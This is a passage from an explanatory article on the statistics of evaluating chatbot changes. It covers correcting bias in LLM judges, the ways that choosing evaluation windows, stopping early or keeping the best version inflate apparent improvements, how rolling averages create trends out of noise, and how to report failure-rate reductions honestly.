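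If the judge is poor enough, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human scores alone. PPI++, a refinement of the method, avoids this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates, with less weight on the corrected one the worse the judge predicts the human scores. In this example, the corrected estimate would get a weight of about 0.53, for a combined rate of 23.8% and a standard error of 9.8 points. PPI++ is guaranteed to be at least as precise as the human scores alone only in large samples, because the weight has to be estimated.

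The method works without anyone knowing why the judge errs, but humans must score a random sample of the test itself for each version. The Rogan-Gladen formula has an advantage here because it can use a calibration set deliberately filled with failures, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in the test. However, taking a random sample from each version accounts for a judge that treats the versions differently. In Fiedler's biology comparison, only PPI++ clearly put Gemma ahead, although its estimate of 14.9 points was three times the true gap.

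Arawjo gives rules for applying the method to small evaluations. The minimum is 15 human labels per version, and 30 is a better target. If both versions answered the same prompts, humans should score the same prompts for both. Anyone who adjusts the judge's criteria after looking at disagreements must use exchanges outside the labelled sample, because a judge tuned to that sample will look more accurate on it than it is elsewhere.

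### Why high agreement does not make the raw scores safe

Most researchers who check their judge report how often it agreed with humans, then analyse its raw scores without correcting them. For example, in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of multi-turn conversations, one author checked 80 verdicts, 20 for each of four models, and agreed with the judge on quality in 74 of them (92.5%).

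A judge can agree with humans on most exchanges and still misstate the failure rate if its mistakes don't balance out. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge that is right 90% of the time can misstate a rate by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. Suppose the company's chatbot failed in 8 of 40 exchanges both before and after the change. In the first set, the judge catches all 8 failures and adds 4 false alarms. In the second, it misses 4 failures and raises no false alarms. The judge therefore reports 12 failures before the change and 4 after, which is exactly the company's result, even though it agrees with humans 90% of the time in each set. Cohen's kappa for all 80 exchanges is 0.69, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement.

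Arawjo measured how often such errors lead to false findings by simulating comparisons in which nothing had changed. On pass/fail scores, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce a significant difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. On ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was greatest at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures, probably because a very consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one version becomes statistically significant.

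His demonstration with real data uses 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Six judges from different providers scored every essay, and their average score had a kappa of 0.66 with trained human raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had scored essays on one topic about 0.15 points too high and essays on another slightly too low. Prediction-powered inference, using human scores for only the 120 sampled essays, gave a p-value of 0.31. Across 300 different random choices of the essays with human scores, the corrected test found a significant difference only 5% of the time.

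The example also weakens the case for panels of judges, because combining their verdicts can't correct a mistake they all share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting did not reliably improve judges' accuracy because their errors were not independent. Panels can still reduce random error. Scale reports that combining three judges with differently worded prompts at least halved the variance of its results.

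A judge's bias can also hide an improvement. In another of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses artificial data, new instructions make a chatbot's feedback plainer and shorter, but the judge scores longer feedback higher. Over 60 items, the judge's scores show no difference between the versions. Its agreement with 15 human scores per version is high, at 0.83, yet the corrected analysis estimates that the new version is 1.43 points better on a 25-point scale, close to the 1.5 points built into the data.

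Arawjo concludes that researchers should correct a judge's scores however well the judge seems to agree with humans. Agreement still helps them decide whether to use a judge at all, and the relevant measure is the squared correlation between human and judge scores. At 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 for pass/fail scores, using the judge is equivalent to having roughly 50% more human labels, provided there are many more exchanges than labels. Below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing.

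### Having humans score every exchange

Any judge can save only a limited amount of human labeling. With unlimited judge scores, the best possible correction gives the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate at judging than the tested model is at its task, so such a judge can replace at most half of the human labels. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, the savings were usually smaller, and they exceeded one half only when strong judges scored a much weaker model.

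The limit does not apply where judging is much easier than the task itself. Recognizing that a chatbot has given in to a false claim may well be easier than resisting an insistent user, so the company could cut the human labels it needs by more than half. But a judge of constant quality becomes less useful as the chatbot improves. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, each human label used with it would be worth up to 2.9 labels used alone for the old version, which failed often. For the new version, which fails only 6% of the time if the judge's errors have not changed, each would be worth at most 1.7.

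These factors also assume an unlimited number of judged exchanges. With only 40 per version, the judge's scores add little once humans have met Arawjo's target of 30 labels. By his formula, those 30 labels plus the judge's scores would be worth about 36 human labels for the old version and 34 for the new one. Labelling the other ten exchanges by hand would bring the total to 40 and remove the need for a correction. Arawjo's software does not offer the correction for fewer than 50 judged items, and he advises labelling everything by hand unless the set is too large or too costly to label.

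People can usually score tens of exchanges without a model judge. The human scorers in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* took 5 to 10 minutes to rate ten replies to a conversation on seven attributes. At that pace, one person could score all 80 of the company's exchanges in about an hour. Specialist scorers cost more, and human scores can still be wrong. Even the clinicians in OpenAI's evaluation often disagreed with one another, and a more polished style may also sway people. The company should therefore use at least two scorers, shuffle the replies from both versions together, hide which version wrote each one, and decide in advance how to settle disagreements.

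A model judge becomes worthwhile when a test has too many exchanges for people to read. If humans scored everything, showing that failures at least halved would take about 540 independent exchanges per version. If the company's judge scored enough exchanges, humans could score only roughly 190 replies from the old version and 315 from the new one.

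## Choosing which stretch of results to report

The calculations so far assume that the company collected 40 exchanges under each set of instructions and reported all of them. If it had collected 200 and reported only the best 40, the improvement in its headline could be due entirely to luck, even with correct arithmetic and a perfect judge. The *evaluation window* is the stretch of a longer record that supplies a reported figure, and anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can make an improvement appear where there is none.

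### How choosing a window creates an improvement

Suppose the new instructions do nothing and the chatbot keeps failing in 30% of exchanges. A set of 40 independent exchanges then contains 12 failures on average, and 7 or fewer about 5.5% of the time. If the company runs 200 exchanges and divides them into five blocks of 40, the probability that at least one block has 7 or fewer failures is 1 − (1 − 0.055)⁵, or about 25%. By reporting only that block, the company could announce that failures fell from 30% to 17.5% or less, a reduction of about 42% or more.

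A window that can start anywhere gives the company more chances. A record of 200 exchanges contains 161 stretches of 40. Because they overlap, they are worth far fewer than 161 separate tries, but a lucky run that straddles two blocks now counts in full. (A rolling average plots all of these windows, so its lowest point is the best of them.)

| Failures in the reported window | One block, chosen beforehand | Best of five blocks | Best of 161 overlapping windows |
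|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 5.5% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 or fewer | 0.3% | 1.3% | 6.5% |

The bottom row matches the company's result. If the true failure rate were still 30%, a block of 40 exchanges chosen beforehand would almost never contain 4 or fewer failures, but the best window of 40 in a record of 200 would do so about one time in fifteen. A reader who sees only "4 of 40" can't tell whether the company chose the block beforehand or picked the best window afterward.

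Choosing both the before and after blocks is worse than choosing only one. If the true failure rate stayed at 20%, two blocks planned in advance would show 12 or more failures before the change and 4 or fewer after it about once in 150 attempts. If the company picked the worst of five blocks before the change and the best of five after it, it would find a gap at least that wide about once in eight attempts.

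### A baseline taken from a bad spell

A company may change its instructions because of a bad batch of results, then use that batch as the baseline. This is more common than deliberately picking the worst block, and it has much the same effect. Suppose the true failure rate is always 20% and the company acts whenever a set of 40 exchanges contains 12 or more failures. The sets that prompt action contain 12.9 failures on average, or 32%. The next set contains 8 on average, or 20%, even if the change does nothing, so a useless change appears to cut failures by 38%. After a baseline of exactly 12 failures, the next set has 6 or fewer 29% of the time, and the company could then announce that failures had at least halved.

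Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It also occurs when some of the bad results reflect a real problem. Suppose a company tests many topics whose true failure rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 40 exchanges per topic, chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The share of the variance that comes from real differences between topics is

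5² / (5² + 6.3²) = 0.39

so a topic with an observed rate of 30%, ten points above average, has an expected true rate of only about 24%. The other six points are luck and would tend to disappear in a second test.

The remedy is to measure the baseline again after choosing what to work on. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains*, when they needed mathematics problems that a language model solved about half the time. They picked 1,163 problems based on eight attempts at each. Before training the model, they measured it again with 128 attempts at each problem and used only this second measurement as the baseline. The scores still regressed towards the mean, but before the baseline instead of after it. For the company, the same precaution would require another 40 exchanges with the old instructions, preferably run alongside those with the new instructions.

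### Dropping the start and stopping at a good moment

Suppose the company actually ran 50 exchanges with the new instructions and found 10 failures, 6 of them in the first 10 exchanges. If it drops those 10 exchanges as a "settling-in" period, 4 failures in 40 remain. This lowers the failure rate from 20% to 10% and raises the calculated reduction in that rate from 33% to 67%.

A settling-in period can be real, for example if the simulated user opens with small talk that gives the chatbot no chance to fail. In that case the company can decide before the test to exclude the period, and exclude it from the baseline too. But if customers will go through the same period, the result should include failures from it.

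The company could also check the results as they arrive and stop once they look good. An ordinary test with a 5% threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when it is run once, at a planned sample size. With five evenly spaced looks at the growing data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%, and with ten looks to about 19%. The increase is smaller than for separate samples because each look includes all the earlier data. Someone who kept testing forever would be certain to get a false alarm eventually. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee in the same way.

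Many evaluations stop early. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, lists budget limits, withdrawn models and interim results as common reasons. Stopping early harms the statistics if the scores prompted the decision, but not if the money ran out for reasons unrelated to the scores.

The choice of endpoint can also make a training method look better than it is. Xu and colleagues trained a model for three rounds on answers that agreed with the majority of its own attempts. Its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.5% after two rounds, then fell to 59.0% after the third. Meanwhile, the number of problems it could no longer solve reliably rose from 59 to 88. They point out that the method would have looked better in a study that stopped after the second round.

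### Keeping the best of several versions

Trying several sets of instructions and reporting the best one is the same as choosing the best of several blocks. In the table, every version is assumed to have a true failure rate of 30% and is tested on its own 40 exchanges.

| Versions tried | Chance that the best has 7 or fewer failures | Average rate of the best | Apparent reduction from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
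| 1 | 5.5% | 30% | none |
| 2 | 11% | 26% | 14% |
| 5 | 25% | 22% | 27% |
| 10 | 43% | 19% | 36% |
| 20 | 68% | 17% | 43% |

Scoring the same replies on several criteria, or testing several checkpoints saved during training, also makes it more likely that the best result is high by chance. These results tend to be correlated, so ten criteria usually inflate the best figure less than ten independent tests would.

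Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect on eleven language models. They used two automatic search methods to find better instructions for answering questions in mathematics and law, then scored the shortlisted instructions on a separate set of questions and compared ways of reporting the result. Picking the best instructions and reporting their score on the same questions gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the researchers' reference. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in quality, because the reference gives nearly equal weight to every shortlisted candidate, including the weaker ones. Repeatedly picking the winner on one part of the questions and scoring it on the rest lowered the reported figures by 0.7 to 0.9 points on average, which is a better estimate of how much of the winner's score was luck.

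When the versions are very similar, the winner may be almost arbitrary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four versions of a tool for interpreting the inner workings of language models, training each three times. On several of the standard measures, a different version won in each of the three sets of training runs.

### Automated searches that reuse one test

Software can now repeat this selection hundreds of times without supervision. One model proposes changes to an AI system, and the software keeps each change that raises the score on a fixed test. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) studied such a loop using a test of 40 mathematics problems, the same size as the company's. ZayxShawn used another 120 problems to check whether each accepted change to the instructions had really helped.

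In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful line whose removal would bring a large gain. The loop usually found this improvement, but 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted brought no gain on the 120 problems. In another experiment, no large gain was available and the model's answers varied at random. The loop still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no gain, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. These figures are rough because the study used three small models from one family, with three to five runs per condition, and 120 problems are too few to detect a slight gain. But when no large gain was available, the stricter rules in the same study accepted fewer than one change per run on average, and these limitations can't explain so large a difference.

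Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran a longer search with much more data. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover. A fixed set of 2,000 examples decided which changes to keep, and 50,000 other examples, which the search never used, showed whether they were real improvements. Sun and colleagues compared eight rules for accepting changes, with 30 runs of each. Four of them show the trade-off:

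| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False improvements in 30 runs | True gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of the round, if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Same test, 5% divided among all 1,600 possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE, the researchers' own method | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

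About 19% of the changes accepted under the first rule were false improvements, and the worst rule reached 20.7%. A larger test helped little, since the first rule still accepted 71 false improvements with 10,000 examples. REUSE accepted no false improvements in about 96 changes, but by the rule of three its true error rate could still be around 3%.

When a search uses the scores on a set of examples to choose its next proposals, those proposals are partly fitted to the examples, and counting the comparisons does not solve this problem. REUSE limits the fitting by giving the search only its decision to accept or reject each change, never the scores. It then divides its 5% error allowance among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred.

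A test with 40 exchanges is too small for this protection. With eight candidates per round, REUSE allows each candidate in the first round an error probability of about 0.16%. By the tenth round, if it has accepted two changes, this falls to about two in a billion. A new version would then have to do better than the current version on at least 29 exchanges and worse on none. The company's baseline failed on only 12 exchanges, so no new version could do better on more than 12.

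### Correcting for the choice

The easiest remedy is to write down the window, the exclusions, the criteria and the stopping point before the test starts. This requires no extra exchanges, but it commits the company to reporting the planned figure even if another stretch of the record looks better.

If the company has already chosen among several results, it can correct for the number of comparisons by multiplying the p-value by that number, which is called the *Bonferroni correction*. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.048 for the drop from 12 failures to 4. If this was the best of five versions, the corrected p-value is 0.24. The correction works for any set of comparisons, but it is too strict when the results overlap heavily. For 161 overlapping windows, it is better to shuffle the order of the conversations in the whole record thousands of times, pick the best window each time, and count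 how often that window is at least as good as the reported one. Both methods require an honest count of everything the company tried.

A company can also plan to check its results five times. If it uses a threshold of about 1.6% at each check instead of 5%, the overall chance of a false alarm stays near 5%.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Some newer tests let the company check its results as often as it likes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains such a test as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has improved. The bet is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis.

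ZayxShawn's version needs only a few lines of code. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the prompts on which the two models disagree. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes half of their money on the new model at every disagreement. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the models are equally good, the average amount of money stays at 1, so the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every prompt and declare an improvement as soon as the bettor has at least 20 units.

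Suppose the company's new instructions fix nine replies and break one, which is one of the patterns that turn 12 failures into 4. The bettor finishes with

1.5⁹ × 0.5 = 19.2

and the test just misses its threshold. Only if the loss came ninth or tenth would the company have been able to stop with a positive result, since eight wins in a row bring the money to 25.6. Dividing 1 by the final amount gives a p-value that is valid whenever the company stops, a conversion that *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) sets out. Here it is 0.052. The exact test for a sample size fixed beforehand, looking only for an improvement, gives 0.011. The difference is the price of being free to stop at any time.

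Exchanges from the same conversation should not count as separate bets. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* handles dependent scores by betting on whole independent episodes. Under this method, the company would place one bet per scenario, on whether the new version failed less often. With eight scenarios, the new version would have to fail less often in all eight.

The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. A company that tested twenty useless versions this way could still expect to accept up to one of them.

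### Comparing a model with itself

The company could estimate how often its procedure produces a 67% reduction when nothing has changed. It would run the old instructions twice, label the second set of results "new" and carry out every step of its analysis, including the choice of window. It would then repeat this many times. Any improvement would come from the evaluation, since both sets use the same model and instructions.

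Xu and colleagues applied this check to claims that language models can improve by training on their own answers. Some researchers count the problems that a model failed in every attempt before training but solved at least once afterwards. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice on the same 60 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each problem in each test. In the second test, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first, an apparent success rate of 28% without any training. It solved each of the seven only once in 128 attempts. Because the measure selects problems on which the model has just done as badly as possible, some improvement is expected from regression to the mean alone.

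| Model | Share of previously unsolved problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Untrained, average of 110 comparisons | 18% |
| Trained on its own answers that matched the correct solution | 32% |
| Trained on its own majority answers, three training runs | 17%, 19% and 36% |
| Trained on a stronger model's answers, three training runs | 55% to 67% |

The untrained model's result ranged from 0% to 36% across the 110 comparisons, so this measure cannot distinguish the two kinds of self-training from no training. The check is more convincing because it did show a clear improvement from training on a stronger model's answers. Xu and colleagues also used a more sensitive test, which compared each problem's result with 1,408 attempts by the untrained model. They found that self-training improved results on some problems, mostly ones the model could already solve occasionally.

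One comparison of a model with itself is not enough. In one such comparison, requiring two correct answers instead of one reduced the untrained model's apparent gains from 7 to none, but over all 110 comparisons the rate of apparent gains was still 5.8%. Estimates based on four evaluations of the untrained model ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine to get reliably within two points of 5.8%. The company would have to pay for these evaluations, whereas Xu and colleagues got them free because each of their training experiments began by testing the same untrained model.

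The same study includes a test close in size to the company's. It measured whether self-training made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, using 50 prompts with four replies to each. For the model trained on its majority answers, refusals fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 percentage points in three runs of the test. All three runs compared the same two models, yet the 11.5-point drop was statistically significant. Reporting only that run would have suggested a safety problem that the other two did not support. Xu and colleagues concluded only that any change was probably smaller than about 11 points.

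Chanin recommends treating a difference between two single runs as real only if it exceeds about 3.9 times the standard deviation of five runs of an unchanged system. The textbook standard error of the company's baseline rate is 7.2 percentage points. If its five runs had that standard deviation, the threshold would be 28 points, well above the 20-point reduction it reported.

### Exploring on one set and claiming on another

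Developers may fairly object that they cannot improve a chatbot if these rules govern their everyday work, because they need to try many instructions, look at partial results, abandon bad ideas early and follow up the promising ones. Sun and colleagues' results support this objection. The rule that kept the best score accepted 75 false improvements, but its final program was as good as the one REUSE produced, and the reused test overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points. With thousands of examples, careless selection did more damage to individual claims of improvement than to the product. ZayxShawn's results suggest that a search guided by 40 examples can also damage the product.

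The company can still explore freely if it tests its final claim on separate exchanges. It would set aside some scenarios at the start and use the others however it liked. Once it had chosen a version, it would freeze the instructions, run the old and new versions on the reserved scenarios and publish the result whatever it was. If the company had picked the best of five versions that each had a true failure rate of 30%, the winner's failure rate would average 22% during exploration but 30% on the fresh exchanges.

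The reserved scenarios should be new, not further runs of the scenarios used for exploration, because instructions that the company tuned on eight false claims may work only for those eight. The reserved set also has to be large enough to support the claim, but the exploration set can be much smaller because no published figure depends on it.

A reserved set works only once. If the company revises the instructions because the result is disappointing, the reserved exchanges become part of the exploration, and the next claim needs a fresh set.

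## What a rolling average hides

A company that doesn't want to pick one stretch of its record can plot a rolling average, in which each point is the mean of the last w scores and w is the length of the window. The line is much smoother than the individual scores, which makes it an attractive way to show a falling failure rate. In a record of a few dozen exchanges, however, much of that smoothness comes from counting the same scores in many points.

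### A short example by hand

Suppose the invented company doesn't change its chatbot, and the true failure rate stays at 30%. The company scores 40 independent exchanges in order, writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

| Exchanges | Scores | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 5 |
| 11–20 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 2 |
| 21–30 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 4 |
| 31–40 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 |

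With w = 10, the first point comes at exchange 10, where the window holds 5 failures and the rolling failure rate is 50%. The next window drops exchange 1 and adds exchange 11. Both are passes, so the rate stays at 50%. The third window drops the failure at exchange 2 and adds a pass, so the rate falls to 40%. The fourth drops a pass and adds the failure at exchange 13, which returns the rate to 50%.

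Over the remaining exchanges, the line falls to 20% by exchange 19, climbs back to 40% at exchange 25 and finishes at 10%. Nothing about the chatbot changed, but most readers would see early progress, a setback, a recovery and an overall drop of 80% in failures.

Each point is a failure rate from only ten exchanges. If the true rate is 30%, its standard deviation is

√(0.3 × 0.7/10) = 0.145

or 14.5 percentage points. About 15% of separate sets of ten would contain five or more failures, and another 15% would contain one or none, so neither end of the line is unusual. The plot gives no hint of this, because one step along the line can never change the rate by more than 10 points.

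### Why neighbouring points resemble each other

Two windows that end k exchanges apart have w − k scores in common, as long as k is less than w. If the scores are independent and each has variance v, only the shared scores contribute to the covariance between the two averages, which is (w − k)v/w². Each average has variance v/w. Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation:

1 − k/w

With w = 10, neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.9, points five exchanges apart have a correlation of 0.5, and points ten or more apart have none. (When exchanges from the same conversation resemble each other, the correlation is higher still.)

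A ten-exchange rolling average turns forty exchanges into 31 points, but those exchanges contain only four separate blocks of ten. Averaging the 31 points estimates the overall failure rate about as precisely as 3.5 independent points would, because exchanges near either end of the record appear in fewer windows and so count for less. Exchange 1 appears in one window, for example, and exchange 20 in ten.

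Statistical software doesn't account for the shared scores unless the analyst provides for them. An ordinary straight line fitted to the 31 rolling averages falls by 0.79 percentage points per exchange, with a p-value below 0.0001. That p-value assumes the averages are independent, which gives the slope a standard error of 0.16 points. Allowing for the shared scores raises the standard error to about 0.76, so the slope is only about one standard error from zero. A line fitted to the 40 raw scores is steeper, falling by 1.03 points per exchange, but its p-value is about 0.10.

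Examples like this would be common. By a rough calculation, even if the true failure rate never changed, the trend test on 31 rolling points would find a significant slope more than half the time instead of the intended 5%.

Statisticians have developed methods for working with overlapping data. Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved inference in regression with overlapping observations*, rewrite the regression so that the outcomes no longer overlap, which removes the correlation that the overlap created. Ling, Wu and Chen, in *Multiple testing in rolling-window analysis via p-value combination*, deal with the false alarms from testing each window separately by combining the windows' p-values into one overall test. A company that still has its raw scores can avoid both problems by testing those scores instead.

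### Waves made from noise

The rise and fall in the example is typical of averaged noise. Slutzky (1937), in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, demonstrated this with the last digits of numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery. He added the digits ten at a time, moving forward one digit at each step. The digits had no pattern, but the sums rose and fell in waves. He plotted 126 of the sums against an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves looked very similar.

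The British statistician George Udny Yule independently made a similar discovery. *The Meaning of Slutsky* (Mahon and Davies, 2009) defines the *Slutsky-Yule effect* this way: a moving sum or average of a random series may oscillate even though the original series does not. The waves come from small clusters of high or low scores, which random scores always contain. Each cluster stays in the window for several steps and holds the average up or down. With w = 10, the average crosses its long-run level roughly once every seven exchanges, so a record of 40 exchanges can show two or three apparent phases.

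The match with the English economy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Slutzky chose which sums to plot and gave them their own scale. Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, points out that the likeness could have been a coincidence and that Slutzky's paper showed only that random causes *could* produce business cycles. That possibility is enough to undermine a chart of a chatbot's progress, because a company that presents a wave as an improvement needs to show that noise would not have produced a similar one.

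Smoothing a line twice makes the illusion stronger. Slutzky showed that successive changes in a single ten-item sum are uncorrelated, so a fall does not make another fall more likely. When he summed those sums, the correlation between successive changes rose to 0.85. The curve then seemed to have momentum, and one section had a nearly regular rhythm for six periods. A team could smooth twice by accident if it exported a rolling average from one tool and another tool smoothed it again for display.

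An autocorrelation plot, a common check for real structure, can also mislead. It shows how strongly a series correlates with itself at each distance. McElroy (2012), in *The perils of inferring serial dependence from sample autocorrelations*, simulated 50 points of a four-item moving sum of noise, in which the true correlation is zero at distances of four or more. The plot still showed smooth waves at those distances, and some of them passed the software's significance limits of about ±0.28, which assumed independent points. None reached the correct limits of ±0.46.

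Pollock, an econometrician at the University of Leicester, argues that people now blame smoothing for too much and that the filters economists commonly use today cannot create spurious cycles. Even if he is right about those filters, a plain rolling average of ten scores is the same operation Slutzky performed on the lottery digits, except that the average also divides by ten.

### Reading a change from the line

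Suppose the company introduces its new instructions after exchange 40, and the true failure rate drops at once from 30% to 10%. The next point on the line averages nine old scores and one new one, and only the tenth point after the change uses only new scores. On average, the line falls by 2 percentage points per exchange, so an immediate improvement looks like gradual learning. Some software centres each window on its point, which includes later exchanges and makes the line start to fall before the company has changed anything. Starting a new average at the change avoids both distortions.

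Official statisticians know this problem from unemployment figures. Each month, the UK's Office for National Statistics publishes an average over three months. It advises readers to compare July to September with April to June, not with June to August. July to September and June to August share two months, so the difference between them depends only on how September differs from June. The Scottish Government's *FAQ navigating labour market statistics* calls changes between overlapping periods "unreliable and difficult to interpret". Journalists make such comparisons anyway. BBC News' *Why do we report unemployment every month?* gives the example of some outlets reporting an unexpected rise in unemployment when the rate went from 7.1% to 7.2% between overlapping periods.

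In the invented series, the rolling failure rate falls from 30% at exchange 34 to 10% at exchange 39. The two windows share exchanges 30 to 34, so the whole drop comes from replacing exchanges 25 to 29, which contain two failures, with exchanges 35 to 39, which contain none. The last step down, at exchange 39, happens only because the failure at exchange 29 leaves the window.

The order of the exchanges can also be arbitrary. If the company ran its eight conversations at the same time, it could place them along the axis in any order, and reversing the order would turn the 80% fall into a fivefold rise. A rolling average makes sense only if the exchanges are ordered by something meaningful, such as date.

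### The choice of window length

No rule fixes w for a short record, so a company can try several values and keep the one that suits it. The same 40 scores give these results:

| Window length | Points plotted | First point | Last point | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 31 | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| 20 | 21 | 35% | 25% | 29% |

The short window makes the problem seem to disappear, and the long one produces a gentle decline, whose smoothness is a poor reason to trust it more. According to Barnett, the American economist Kuznets, who tested the effect in 1929, explained that the more items a moving average includes, the more closely its neighbouring points should be correlated. With w = 20, the 40 exchanges contain only two separate blocks. A company that uses a rolling average should fix w before it sees the scores, or show the plot for several values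 of w.

### Rare and severe failures

An average also hides how bad individual failures were. On Tang and colleagues' scale, where 4 is the best score and 0 is a failure, nine replies scoring 4 and one scoring 0 average 3.6. Six replies scoring 4 and four scoring 3 also average 3.6, though none of them is a serious failure.

If a chatbot encourages self-harm once in 200 exchanges, a window of 50 exchanges will contain no such reply 78% of the time. When one occurs, the rolling rate rises by 2 percentage points, stays up for 50 exchanges and then drops back. The drop looks like a recovery, but it happens only because the failure has left the window. Kuznets noticed a related effect, that extreme values raise or lower every average that includes them. It is better to list severe failures one by one, with the date and the reply.

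### Where rolling averages are useful

Rolling averages are still useful. TU Delft's *Appendix on Moving Average (optional)*, part of an engineering course, describes the method as a filter that keeps the overall trend and removes rapid fluctuations, which is usually what someone monitoring a live product wants. If w is 1,000 and the failure rate is 30%, the rolling average has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points is easy to see and unlikely to be noise. A seven-day window also removes weekly patterns, because it always contains each day of the week once.

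The ONS also has good reason to average. Its single-month figures use only about a third of the sample, and it warns in *Dataset X01* that they are volatile and may not represent the whole country. The three-month averages are much more reliable. But the ONS says in *Labour Force Survey single month estimates* that, in theory, the movement in the latest single month indicates the latest change better than the difference between two overlapping averages. A rolling average therefore describes the general level over a long record well, but it is a poor tool for dating a change or testing whether one occurred.

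### Better displays for short records

Forty scores fit on one line, so the company can show them all, with a filled dot for each failure, an open dot for each pass and a vertical line wherever the instructions changed. Readers can then see how few failures there are and whether they cluster.

If the company also wants to show rates, it can use separate blocks with an interval for each. The blocks should contain whole conversations where possible, and none should straddle a change. For the invented series, the Wilson intervals and the running total of failures are as follows:

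| Exchanges | Failure rate | 95% interval | Failures so far | Expected at a steady 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50% | 24% to 76% | 5 | 3 |
| 11–20 | 20% | 6% to 51% | 7 | 6 |
| 21–30 | 40% | 17% to 69% | 11 | 9 |
| 31–40 | 10% | 2% to 40% | 12 | 12 |

All four intervals include 30%. Even the first and last blocks, which differ the most, give a p-value of only 0.14 on Fisher's test.

Plotting the running total of failures is useful because it needs no window. A steady failure rate produces a roughly straight staircase, and a real improvement bends it towards the horizontal. Here the total is never more than 2.5 failures away from a straight line, which is ordinary for 12 failures in random order. Because successive totals are strongly correlated, a bend alone doesn't establish that the failure rate changed, though it is a reason to run a test.

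A *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, adds limits to a plot of separate blocks. The centre line is the baseline failure rate p, and the limits usually lie three standard deviations on either side:

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of exchanges per block. Points inside the limits count as ordinary variation. For a baseline of 30% and blocks of ten, the limits are −13% and 73%. No failure rate can be below zero, so even a perfect block could not signal an improvement. The lower limit rises above zero only with blocks of at least 22 exchanges.

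With blocks of 40, the limits are 8.3% and 51.7%, and the company's 4 failures in 40 (10%) fall just inside them. The three-deviation rule is strict to keep false alarms rare over hundreds of blocks, so a single planned comparison can use a looser standard. But the chart treats the 30% baseline as exact, whereas the company estimated it from 40 exchanges. A control chart is therefore more useful once the company has a long baseline and keeps testing the chatbot after the change.

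## How to report a reduction in failures

Suppose the new instructions really do make the company's chatbot fail 67% less often, and the result isn't due to luck, the judge or the choice of exchanges. People who read the announcement still wouldn't know how often the chatbot fails or how many failures the instructions prevent. They would need the two failure rates the company used to calculate the percentage, which it didn't publish.

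### One percentage at three baselines

Falls from 30% to 10%, from 3% to 1%, and from 0.3% to 0.1% are all relative reductions of 67%. The absolute reductions, however, are 200, 20 and 2 failures per 1,000 exchanges.

| Failure rate | Failures avoided per 1,000 exchanges | Exchanges per failure avoided | Sample per version to show a fall | Sample per version to show at least a halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
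| 30% to 10% | 200 | 5 | 62 | 540 |
| 3% to 1% | 20 | 50 | 770 | 6,300 |
| 0.3% to 0.1% | 2 | 500 | 7,800 | 63,000 |

The sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the reduction if the exchanges are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. Someone who reads only "67% fewer failures" can't tell whether a test of 40 exchanges was a little too small or about 200 times too small.

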